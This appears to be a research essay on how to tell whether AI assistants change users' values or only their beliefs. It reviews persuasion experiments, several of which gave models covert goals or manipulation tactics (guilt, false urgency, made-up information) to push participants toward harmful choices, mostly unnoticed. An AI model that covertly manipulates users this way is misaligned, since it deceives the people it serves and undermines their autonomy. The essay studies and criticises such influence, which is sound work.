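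The method also fails if people assume the options have features that the descriptions don't mention. Suppose the assistant has convinced the user that well-paid jobs are more secure. The user will then see job C as more secure than job D and be more likely to choose it, and the investigator will mistake a belief change for a weight change. Stating how secure each job is would prevent this error. Since no description can include everything, the investigator should read the conversations to see which beliefs the assistant might have affected, and ask the user about those separately.

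### When learning changes a weight

Sometimes a person has a good reason to change a weight. Suppose the assistant helps the user work out what a parent's care will cost, and it is more than the user expected. Pay now matters more to the user, even in a choice between jobs C and D, and nobody has bypassed the user's reasoning. The investigator can test this explanation by asking the user to choose again as if someone else were paying for the care. If the weight on pay falls back from 0.7 to 0.4, the user learned something about what money is needed for. If it stays at 0.7, the cost of care doesn't explain the change.

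Other kinds of learning can't be reduced to a fact that can be assumed away. Someone who moves to a new city may know how far away their friends will be and only later discover what it is like to live at that distance. If they then value ties with friends more, most people would say they had learned something. Franklin and colleagues point out that behaviour often comes before a preference and helps create it, so a user might also come to value those ties more by living with the choice.

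So a measured weight change is not yet evidence of harm. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) say in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that anyone alleging harm must specify a bad outcome and then examine whether using the AI led to it.

### What a full test needs

The table lists six requirements for a convincing test. Most concern whether the assistant caused a change in what the user wants. The others help decide whether that was wrong.

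| Requirement | Why it is needed | Cause or wrongness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised control group | The user might have changed anyway | Cause |
| Measures before and after | Opposite changes can cancel out in an average | Cause |
| Separate measures of beliefs and values | New information might explain the choice | Cause |
| Follow-up after the conversations end | The change might be a passing mood | Cause, and how serious any harm is |
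| Check on awareness | Users who guess the purpose may answer to suit it, and hidden influence may be worse than open influence | Both |
| User's verdict after disclosure | The user may or may not object to the influence | Wrongness |

**The control group.** Li and colleagues give the example of a user who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. Randomly assigning people to assistants makes isolated people about equally likely to end up in either group. Suppose the average weight on pay rises from 0.40 to 0.55 among people whose assistant dwells on pay, and from 0.40 to 0.47 in the control group, whose assistant gives pay and ties equal time. The effect of dwelling on pay is then 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08, about half of the 0.15 that a study without a control group would have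 reported.

The result depends on what the researchers have the control group do. Comparing an assistant that dwells on pay with a balanced one measures the effect of the emphasis. Comparing it with no assistant also includes the effect of thinking about the decision for three weeks, or of having an assistant to talk to. Political scientists couldn't change Gary's steel company to see what effect it had, but an AI company can easily give half its users a different version of an assistant.

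A trial can still miss influence that duplicates another influence in a person's life. Lukes imagines two people who each do enough on their own to change a third person's behaviour. Both exercise power in what he calls the operative sense, but neither makes a difference to the result, so neither exercises power in the effective sense. If everyone in the control group has a friend who keeps talking about money, a trial might find no effect, even though the assistant would have influenced people without such a friend. A trial measures only effective power, and only for its participants in their actual circumstances.

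If half the users go from giving pay a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 and the other half go from 0.4 to 0.2, the average doesn't change. Researchers who measured everyone beforehand would see that individual weights had changed much more than in the control group. Li and colleagues warn that averages can hide a group of people who are harmed, but also that comparisons between subgroups are unreliable unless they are well designed. Anyone who divides users in enough ways will find a group that seems to have changed, which is the danger Polsby described. Asking beforehand may also get people thinking about pay. Researchers can check for this by giving some participants only the later questions.

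Researchers can ask users again a month after the conversations end, much as they might watch what people do once they are no longer under someone's power. If a single user's weight stays at 0.7, the influence may have lasted, or the user may have reached 0.7 without it. A control group shows where similar people ended up without the influence, so researchers can tell whether it lasted on average. A weight that quickly returns to 0.4 suggests a passing mood, but the user can still suffer lasting harm by signing a contract in the meantime.

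Researchers should wait until after the last measurement to ask participants what they thought the study was about and whether they noticed the assistant favouring anything, because asking earlier would reveal the study's purpose. If the weight participants gave to pay rose only among those who guessed the purpose, they may have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. If it rose among people who noticed nothing, that explanation is less likely, and a theorist who defines manipulation as hidden influence would be more concerned.

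At the end, the researchers show each user how the assistant was set up, how often it brought up pay, and what the control group came to prefer. People never have that last comparison in ordinary life. The researchers then ask whether the user wants to keep the new weight they give to pay, and whether they object to how they came to have it. Since the assistant may also have influenced the user's approval, researchers should show the same record to the control group and ask how they would feel about being treated this way. If most of the control group would object but most of the users who had this assistant approve, there is reason to distrust that approval.

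Researchers have to complete the follow-up before telling users about the influence, because telling them may undo it. This means researchers spend a month knowing that they may have changed how somebody weighs a real decision, without telling that person. They can avoid this by using imaginary jobs, but then they are studying choices that have no consequences for the user.

A feasible test also makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance. Lukes argues that a drug company that sells a dangerous product has power over its customers even if its scientists didn't know about the danger, because they could have checked. He says cigarette companies did not have this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. An AI company that could run such a trial but doesn't is in the same position as the drug company.

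### Questionnaires for values

Fresh options measure the weights people use in one kind of decision. Researchers can use a questionnaire to find out whether people's broader goals have changed. The best-known ones come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguished ten basic values, including achievement, power, security and benevolence. His Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people in a sentence or two each, such as one who wants to be rich and own expensive things and another who is loyal to friends. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. Some respondents rate almost everyone as similar to themselves, so researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating from their scores. The adjusted scores show how much each value matters to a person relative to the others, much as weights do.

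The questionnaire fits the job example only roughly. The ten-value version counts wanting to be rich as part of power, along with wanting to be in charge of others. A user who cares more about pay because they need to cover the rent may not identify with either description. The user could also value loyalty as much as before but give it less weight in this decision. If only the choices changed, that would suggest influence over a decision, but if the questionnaire answers changed too, that would suggest that a value had shifted.

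Researchers need to ask about beliefs separately, preferably using questions with checkable answers, such as how long the train takes or what a flat costs. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, survey other established questionnaires, including ones for well-being, loneliness, and dependence on a chatbot, that could help show whether a change has made someone's life worse. They recommend giving such questionnaires to people rather than to models, and measuring the model's effects as those of an intervention, as researchers would with a treatment.

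Some researchers hope to replace the questionnaire with a language model that estimates a person's values from what they write. Mitchell and colleagues see promise in this but warn that, without proper validation, such estimates are only weak approximations that depend on the context. That dependence is a particular problem for detecting AI influence, because a user whose assistant keeps asking about salary will write a lot about salary, regardless of how much they value it.

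### Why the test should last for weeks

Mitchell and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on persuasion within a single session and neglected subtler influence spread over many. There is a statistical reason to study longer periods as well. Suppose people's measured weights on pay vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each conversation raises the weight by 0.01. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about

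n = 16 × (0.2/d)²

people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of d. For one conversation, d is 0.01 and n is 6,400. After ten conversations, if the effects add up, d is 0.1 and n is only 64. A single-session trial with a few hundred participants would probably find nothing, even if regular users were changing a great deal.

The effects of separate sessions may not add up. People could get bored with the assistant's enthusiasm for pay or start to resist it, and a correction in one conversation could undo the effect of several others. Multiplying the result of one session by the number of sessions could therefore be misleading. A longer trial with repeated measurements would show whether the weight people give to pay keeps rising, levels off or falls back.

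Longer controlled trials are practical. Mitchell and colleagues describe several three- or four-week trials that measured outcomes such as loneliness, psychological dependence on an AI model, and how people saw their relationships. These outcomes don't measure what people value, but the same design could include fresh options and a values questionnaire.

Participants in such trials have to talk to the assistant on a schedule, and some drop out. If the people who find the talk about pay irritating are the first to leave, those who remain will seem more influenced than the original group was, so researchers should try to question the ones who left too. People who know researchers are recording them may also hold back, and those who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. An assistant that changes people mainly when they confide in it at night may have much less effect on volunteers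 who talk to it at set times.

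## Do the large persuasion experiments show changed wants or changed beliefs?

Researchers have run randomised trials of AI influence on tens of thousands of people. In most trials, they told a model which way to push and then asked participants about a policy, a candidate or a purchase. The conversations almost certainly changed people's answers. It is much less clear whether participants changed their beliefs or what they cared about, because most of the trials recorded a single rating that depends on both. These trials also studied only directed influence, so they don't show what an assistant does when nobody has told it to push.

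### Political conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these trials, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes, then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, talking to a model moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

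The researchers also varied how the models argued. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points. Personalisation added only 0.43 points, although some versions gave the model the participant's own reasons for their opinion and nine other details, such as age, party and trust in AI.

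*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on real elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump before and after chatting with a model that argued for one of them. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, people who opposed the model's candidate moved by about 10 points.

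Facts again seemed to matter most. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that Lin and colleagues analysed 27 rhetorical strategies and found that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success. Talking about policies also worked better than talking about a candidate's personality. About a third of the effect remained after a month. Waldron says the model became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts.

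### Two ways to gain ten points

Neither team's ratings separate changed beliefs from changed wants. Suppose someone's support for building high-speed rail between cities, instead of improving local buses and trains, rises from 40 to 50 after they talk to a model. As with the two job offers, this could be a belief change, if they learned that the railway would do more for regional growth than they had thought, or a weight change, if they now care more about growth and less about everyday travel. The researchers would record a 10-point gain in both cases. Similarly, a voter might rate a candidate higher after learning what the candidate plans to do about housing or after starting to care more about housing.

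Conspiracy theories are a simpler case, because whether a plot took place doesn't depend on what anybody wants. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports how people explained their change of mind after an AI argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Of those whose belief weakened, 584 gave usable explanations, most of which mentioned the AI's facts, evidence and logic, while far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. People don't always know what persuaded them, but Waldron describes another experiment that supports their explanations, in which the AI's arguments worked even on people who thought they were talking to a human expert. So a conversation with an AI can change a belief by supplying information. The question is how much of the change in political opinion happens the same way.

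### Does the success of facts count against changed wants?

There is a good argument that most of the persuasion in these experiments came from changed beliefs rather than changed wants. If models moved people by changing what they cared about, we might expect moral appeals to do well. Hackenburg and colleagues tested moral reframing, which presents a policy as serving the listener's own moral values. They also tested deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before arguing. Both did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

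However, moral reframing appeals to values people already hold. Telling a patriotic voter that wind farms make the country independent is meant to change the voter's view of wind farms, not their patriotism. In none of the eight strategies they tested did Hackenburg and colleagues instruct the model to make people care more about one thing than another. The poor results for moral reframing therefore show little about whether a model instructed to change people's values would succeed.

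Factual claims also account for only part of the persuasion, so other things about the conversations must have mattered too. Models made an average of 5.6 checkable claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for only 1.7 of the 9.4 points. This calculation assumes that every claim adds the same amount, which may be wrong. But Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the differences in persuasion between conditions, or 75% counting only models that large companies had trained.

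Facts can also change how much weight people give to a consideration. A model might make 25 true claims about regional growth and none about buses. The listener learns a lot about growth, but also spends nine minutes thinking about it and may give it more weight afterwards. David Rand, a senior author on both political studies, makes the related point in Waldron's article that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". In the job example, an assistant that supplied many true facts about salaries would count as highly informative by Hackenburg and colleagues' measure.

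The number of false claims also doesn't show whether participants' wants or beliefs changed. The most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims, so some participants probably acquired false beliefs. The researchers also told one model to make information up, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This is weak evidence that false claims don't increase persuasion, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

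A better test would keep the facts the same and change only the values the model appeals to. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes such an experiment, in which 336 people discussed US defence spending with a chatbot. Every chatbot presented the same accurate facts, but from either a pacifist or a fiscally conservative point of view. Participants' attitudes moved in the intended direction when the chatbot's values matched their own, and tended to move the opposite way when the values clashed.

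Everyone received the same facts, so the facts alone can't explain this. If an appeal to pacifism works on pacifists and backfires on others, the chatbots probably reminded people of values they already had rather than turning anyone into a pacifist. Such a reminder could still make people give those values more weight in one decision, as the talk about pay did in the job example. However, the experiment covered only one topic and one conversation per person.

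Information may affect people's behaviour less than the attitudes they report. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds no correlation, across 15 experimental conditions, between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. Attitudes changed more in conditions where participants said they had learned more, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first study and 0.85 in the second. The correlation between reported learning and behaviour in the second study was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero. Telling models to use information made them better at changing attitudes but no better at getting people to act.

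So something other than information seems to have led people to act. How much they cared may have changed, but they may also have found it awkward to refuse a direct request, or acted on an opinion they already held. Correlations across so few conditions are also imprecise.

Researchers can rule out a change in wants by telling participants what to want. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) does this in one experiment, which assigned people preferences about a set of proposals so that a persuader could succeed only by changing what they knew. In a later experiment with 79 people, participants used their own values, which a persuader could also try to change. OpenAI's o3 model did better than human persuaders in that experiment. Humans had done better in an earlier task, where the target was a computer program with fixed values and the persuader had to work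 with hidden information about it. These results fit the idea that o3 changed people's values, but the later experiment also allowed any style of argument, and the researchers recorded only which proposal people chose.

Some results on political persuasion also conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, whereas smaller recent studies had found no advantage. Akbulut and colleagues also point out a disagreement about personalisation. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. The two teams personalised their messages differently, and neither studied an assistant that had read someone's email for years.

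### Google DeepMind's three domains

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with separate experiments on public policy, personal finance and health. Participants rated two options on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about them, and rated them again.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The control group turned over static cards that favoured one side. The second group talked to a model with a covert goal, such as getting people to support a policy, and instructions not to deceive them. The third group talked to a model with the same kind of goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges.

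Akbulut and colleagues call their main outcome "belief change", but define it as a change in "internal belief or preference". They count a flip when someone who began on one side of 50 ends on the side that the model or cards promoted. Moving from 49 to 51 can therefore count as a flip, while moving from 10 to 45 doesn't. The table gives the percentage of people who flipped among those who initially disagreed with the promoted side, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

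| Domain | Static cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, both models changed significantly more minds than the cards. In health, only the model instructed to manipulate did. The other model did worse than the cards at strengthening the preferences of people who already leaned its way (50% against 58%).

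**Finance.** The largest effects are probably changes in belief. The researchers asked participants to divide $1,000, or a similar sum, between two funds so as to maximise profit over five years, so the goal was fixed. In the British and American versions, the stable fund gained about 8% in a good year and lost about 2% in a bad one, while the risky fund gained or lost about 25%. If p is the probability of a good year, and both funds have good years at the same time, the expected returns in per cent are

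risky fund = 25p − 25(1 − p) = 50p − 25

stable fund = 8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2

and the risky fund does better when p is above 0.575. Someone who raises p from 0.5 to 0.65 after hearing about the future of robotics should switch to the risky fund even if their wants are exactly the same. A person might also switch because losses now frighten them less. In their list of statistical tests, Akbulut and colleagues call the same outcome a change in "risk preference", which shows how easily the two can be confused.

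The health task comes closer to measuring wants. Participants who chose sleep as their topic compared two invented tablets. One put 90% of users to sleep within 20 minutes but left 30% of them groggy the next morning. The other took 60 to 90 minutes and had minimal side effects. Everyone saw these descriptions before the conversation, so the choice depended largely on how much a person minded lying awake compared with feeling groggy.

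Weights may be harder to change than beliefs, but Akbulut and colleagues offer other explanations for why the model had the least effect on health. The health cards contained what looked like user reviews, and persuaded people better than the cards in the other domains. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. And since the cards were one-sided too, a model that does no better than the cards may still have changed people a great deal.

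The results for decisions about money were also mixed. In finance, about 60% of those who had talked to a model staked a bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who had seen cards. There was no significant effect on donations to political groups or on giving up part of a bonus to try a supplement. Some people might have changed their minds without caring enough to pay. Participants went straight from the final questions to a debriefing, so we don't know how long any changes lasted.

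### More manipulation, much the same effect

Manipulation may not be what changed people's minds in the policy conversations, since more of it did not clearly change more minds. Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight manipulative techniques in the conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had asked the persuading model to use them, and in 8.8% when that model had only a covert goal. The two versions flipped 49% and 46% of opponents respectively, a difference small enough to be chance.

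Within conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while attacking an out-group and raising doubts about institutions or other people were associated with more. None of the techniques was significantly associated with behaviour. These correlations don't establish causation, because a model may use guilt only when someone is already resisting. The automatic detector also matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of borderline examples chosen for their difficulty.

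*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar null result in a trial with 233 people. Participants considered either three purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or three emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. For each, they rated one good option and three harmful ones on a 10-point scale, before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One version was designed to help, another to covertly promote one of the harmful options, and the third to do the same with a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

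After talking to the helpful version, participants switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of financial cases and 12.8% of emotional ones. The rates were 61.4% and 42.3% with the hidden aim, and 59.6% and 41.5% with the added tactics. The hidden aim therefore had a large effect on people's choices, but the tactics had no detectable further effect. (The paper's abstract gives different financial figures, including 35.8% for the helpful version.)

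Sabour and colleagues describe these results as shifts in preference, which they are in the everyday sense. But a ranking can change because of a new belief, and that is more likely for some of the harmful options than for others. One product didn't exist, so anyone who chose it had probably been misled about the facts. Another looked cheap but came with a subscription that eventually exceeded the buyer's budget, so anyone who chose it may have overlooked a cost. The third openly cost more than the buyer wanted to spend and had features they didn't need. A participant who came to prefer it might have started to care more about features and less about money. The overall switching rates combine all three options.

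The emotional options are just as ambiguous. People might choose to vent their anger because they now believe it will help, or because they now care more about immediate relief than about repairing the friendship. Participants also answered for an imaginary person whose needs and budget the researchers had made up, and a person can advise somebody else to buy an expensive fitness tracker without wanting one. Like the Google DeepMind team, Sabour and colleagues debriefed everyone at the end and did no follow-up.

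Few participants seem to have noticed the hidden aims. Between 76% and 87% of those who talked to a manipulative version called it helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13% of people spontaneously mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the model had only a hidden aim, and 29% did when it also used the tactics. The tactics may therefore have made the influence easier to spot without making it stronger.

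### Is a moral judgment a belief or a want?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that an AI changed what people value. Its 53 participants, mostly students in their early twenties, rated eight short scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep.

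After each rating, participants spoke with a chatbot for five minutes. In four cases, it discussed the scenario and secretly tried to make people more lenient if they had answered above 5 and stricter if they had answered below 5. In the other four, a different chatbot talked about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. Participants then rated the scenario again, and 47 of them rated it a third time about two weeks later.

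Among participants whom the chatbot pushed in both directions, ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 where it argued for strictness, and reached 4.67 after two weeks. Where it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.49 to 7.10 and then to 6.97. Average ratings in the control scenarios hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that nobody noticed the influence, but they don't report asking participants directly.

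The two-week result is less secure than the title suggests, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them, since chance helped make them extreme (regression to the mean). Teng and colleagues' overall index of persuasion doesn't remove this effect, because it counts any movement in the intended direction as positive for the moral chatbot, but only upward movement for the control chatbot.

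Suppose someone rates two scenarios 8 and 3, and two weeks later rates them 7 and 4 by chance. As proportions of the first ratings, the changes are 1/8 and 1/3. With the moral chatbot, the index counts both changes as successes, and they average 0.23. With the control chatbot, it counts the fall as −1/8, and the average is 0.10. The index would show a difference of 0.13 although neither chatbot had influenced anyone. The real difference after two weeks was also 0.13. Because these ratings are invented, the match doesn't show that chance caused the real result, only that chance could produce one of that size.

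Teng and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing ratings with control ratings on the same side of 5. Immediately after the conversations, only ratings for the scenarios the chatbot had discussed had changed, so the immediate effect holds up. Over the next two weeks, however, control ratings above 5 also fell while ratings for the discussed scenarios stayed about the same, so the gap between them narrowed. Some of the effect may have lasted, but there is little reason to accept the researchers' suggestion that it grew.

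Philosophers disagree about whether a moral judgment is a belief. Cognitivists say that a person who judges that the manager acted wrongly has a true or false belief about the promotion. On that view, Teng and colleagues changed beliefs. Expressivists say the person is expressing disapproval, which is closer to wanting managers not to behave that way, so Teng and colleagues would have changed something more like wants.

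An investigator can find out what changed without resolving that dispute. The scenarios are one sentence long, so participants had to imagine the rest. To encourage leniency, the chatbot was told to bring up motives, pressure and missing information. A participant who became more lenient towards the teacher may have started to picture someone at the end of a terrible week. Both a cognitivist and an expressivist could agree that this is a new belief about the case. Or the participant may have become less bothered by teachers hitting children, which would be a change in what they care about.

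The questions about punishment give some evidence about wants, because how much punishment a person favors is closer to a want on either view. Punishment ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction at first, but there was no overall effect after two weeks. Arguments for leniency didn't significantly reduce the punishment people wanted at any point. Arguments for strictness were followed by higher ratings only at the two-week follow-up, where regression to the mean could also have raised them. Teng and colleagues suggest that punishment ratings changed little because they had told the chatbot to target judgments of immorality, and because people decide on punishment separately.

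Scenarios that the chatbot hadn't discussed would be a better test. Besides the manager who promotes a relative, the eight scenarios include a judge who takes on a friend's criminal case and a player who passes the ball only to close friends. All three are about favouritism, so if talking about the manager had made someone care less about fairness, that person should also have become more lenient towards the judge and the player. Participants saw the scenarios in random order and rated each one just before discussing it. The researchers could therefore compare the first ratings of the judge from people who had already discussed the manager with those from people who hadn't. With only 53 participants, the answer would be very uncertain, but a larger trial could settle it by adding a few new scenarios at the end.

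## Do ordinary conversations change what people value?

In most of the persuasion experiments, someone had told the model what to persuade people of. People who ask an assistant about a job offer are usually talking to a model with no such instructions. If their wants change anyway, tests for coercion and deception may detect nothing, and nobody intended to influence them, as most theories of manipulation require. A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to this situation, and they measured either people's values or their wish to keep talking to an AI.

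### A thinking partner that takes no side

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, ran the experiment closest to the job example. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from Reddit, one at a time and in varying order. In one, the writer must choose between a better-paid, more senior job in another city and staying with a partner in a city they both like. The others concern a young man whose stepfather wants him to study law, and a carer who has signed a lease two hours from his family. After each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice and then completed a third of Schwartz's values questionnaire.

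Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people talked for up to ten minutes to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model was instructed to help people think, but not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The other 50 people, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words that restated considerations already in the dilemma. The text was compiled from the output of the same three models.

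The researchers scored each person's personal focus as

personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5T)/10

where O is openness to change (such as wanting independence), E is self-enhancement (achievement and power), C is conservation (such as security and tradition) and T is self-transcendence (such as care for other people). The weights are the number of questions about each. A score of zero means that someone cares equally about both sides.

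All four groups began below zero, on the social side. Talking to a model raised scores by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, relative to the change in the control group. Dividing by the initial standard deviation of 0.84 gives effect sizes (d) of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. Psychologists get effects of about this size when they set out to change people's values.

The third phase took about six minutes. By the end, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. About a third of this fading was because the control group's scores kept rising, and the rest was because the other groups' scores fell.

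Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. Participants rated achievement and power as more like them than before, while their uncorrected ratings for care for others hardly changed. But anyone choosing between a salary and a partner has to weigh ambition against care for others, and ambition had become relatively more important to the participants.

It is unclear what caused this. Rahman and colleagues suggest that commercial models lean towards the individualistic values of Western countries, which would explain why three companies' models moved people in the same direction. Counting how often each model brought up ambition would help test this. Conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the text and required more effort. Thinking hard about a dilemma may make people more sympathetic to its writer's ambitions, whoever or whatever they discuss it with. A control group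 that wrote notes alone for the same length of time would show whether the model mattered.

Participants were also advising strangers and had nothing at stake. The researchers didn't score which option the advice favoured, so the experiment shows a change in questionnaire answers but not in anyone's choices. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* did measure a choice about defence spending and included a neutral chatbot. But that chatbot was the control, so any change among its users could have come from answering the same question twice.

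### Is a change that fades a change in wants?

Rahman and colleagues think the conversations changed which values were active while people made a judgment, but not their broader hierarchy of values. They compare this to a magnet briefly deflecting a compass needle. If they are right, the conversations could have changed people's preferences without changing their values. Someone who ranks the job first for ten minutes has a preference, but a value has to last longer because it is a goal that guides many of their decisions.

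A sceptic could say that even this goes too far, because only people's attention changed. Someone who has just spent ten minutes discussing career prospects is already thinking about ambition, and may rate it higher on the questionnaire without caring about it more. That would be closer to agenda control, because the conversation changed which considerations came up. Researchers could check by asking half the participants to write a sentence about someone who depends on them just before the questionnaire. If the difference from the control group disappeared among those participants, the conversation had probably only directed their attention. If ambition still counted for more with both considerations in mind, the weight they gave it had changed, even if only briefly.

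Which of these happened makes little difference to someone who acts immediately, and people often consult an assistant just before they decide. In the job example, the user accepts if their weight on pay is above 0.7 when they tell the assistant to submit the form, even if it is back at 0.5 by the evening. Waiting until the next day to decide would protect them from acting on a temporary shift.

Fading also affects whether repeated conversations add up. Suppose each conversation raises a score by k, and a proportion r of any increase remains when the next conversation starts. After many conversations, the total increase just after each one approaches

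k / (1 − r)

If k is 0.4 and nothing remains, the hundredth conversation leaves the user 0.4 points above their starting level, just as the first did. If half remains, the user is eventually 0.8 points above that level after each conversation and 0.4 points above it before the next. The rapid fading in this experiment suggests that r is small for someone who talks to an assistant once a day. But with 50 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, so they could easily have missed a remainder of 0.1.

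The third dilemma was also new to participants. The researchers didn't return to the second dilemma, so some participants may still have seen it differently. And values don't always return to what they were so quickly. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others, which still had detectable effects four weeks later. The effects of directed moral persuasion by a chatbot may also have lasted for two weeks.

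### A month of talking to ChatGPT

Other researchers have studied the desire to talk to the assistant itself. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report an experiment run with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues. They answered separately for a human, so they could say yes to both.

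| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Preference for AI barely changed among people who discussed non-personal topics with ChatGPT every day, so daily use alone was not enough to change it. The amount of emotional conversation doesn't explain the results well either. Preference for AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group as in the personal group, though about 43% of conversations in the personal group were mainly about emotional support, compared with 10% in the open-ended group.

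The groups also differed before the month began, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen AI. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would produce a gap that large in well under 1 in 100 experiments. Dropout may explain the gap. The researchers analysed 981 of the 2,539 people they enrolled, and people who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences and still found that the personal group had three times the odds of choosing AI at the end. But this adjustment can't account for people who left because they came to dislike the conversations.

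*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports other outcomes from the same trial, including loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The updated report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on these outcomes. So the topics people discussed affected whom they wanted to confide in, but had no detectable effect on how lonely or dependent they were. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial can't show how a month with it compares to a month without it.

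### Did they learn something?

People who have never confided in a chatbot may not know what it is like. If they try it and find it more supportive than they expected, their preference can change because they now believe something new about it, as happened with the user who found out about the fast train.

Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments that support this explanation. They asked participants whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one of them for five minutes. The AI had instructions to be supportive and empathetic. Afterwards, people who had talked to it rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected. Among them, those who had preferred a human now rated its support about as highly as those who had preferred an AI did at the start. Beliefs about emotional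 support and judgment best predicted people's initial choices, so a better opinion of the AI's support could be enough to reverse a slight preference.

In these experiments, talking to a human changed people's preferences more than talking to an AI did. According to the published counts, 62.2% of those who talked to a human stranger had wanted an AI to begin with, but only 45.5% said afterward that they would choose one next time. Among those who talked to an AI, the share rose from 67.7% to 70.1%. Most of the difference between the groups afterward therefore came from people who talked to a stranger, and they had found the stranger much less judgmental than they expected.

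The month-long experiment is harder to explain entirely by learning. In the personal group, the share who would choose a human fell by 10.3 points, although the experiment gave them no new experience of confiding in people and they could choose AI without rejecting humans. Perhaps people who already have one good listener feel less need for another. Or perhaps, after a month of instant replies, participants cared more about convenience and less about being known by another person, which would be a weight change. Researchers could test this by describing a new human confidant and a new AI one, and stating how supportive, discreet and available each is. If those who had discussed personal topics gave more weight to availability than the others did, learning about ChatGPT would not explain the difference.

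People may learn something from using a chatbot without learning what matters most. In daily conversations they learn how it feels to confide in a chatbot, but a month may be too short to learn how doing so affects their friendships. Li and colleagues add that repeatedly choosing something is weak evidence of an independent preference, because earlier use may have helped to produce the later choices.

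### Liking it less and wanting it more

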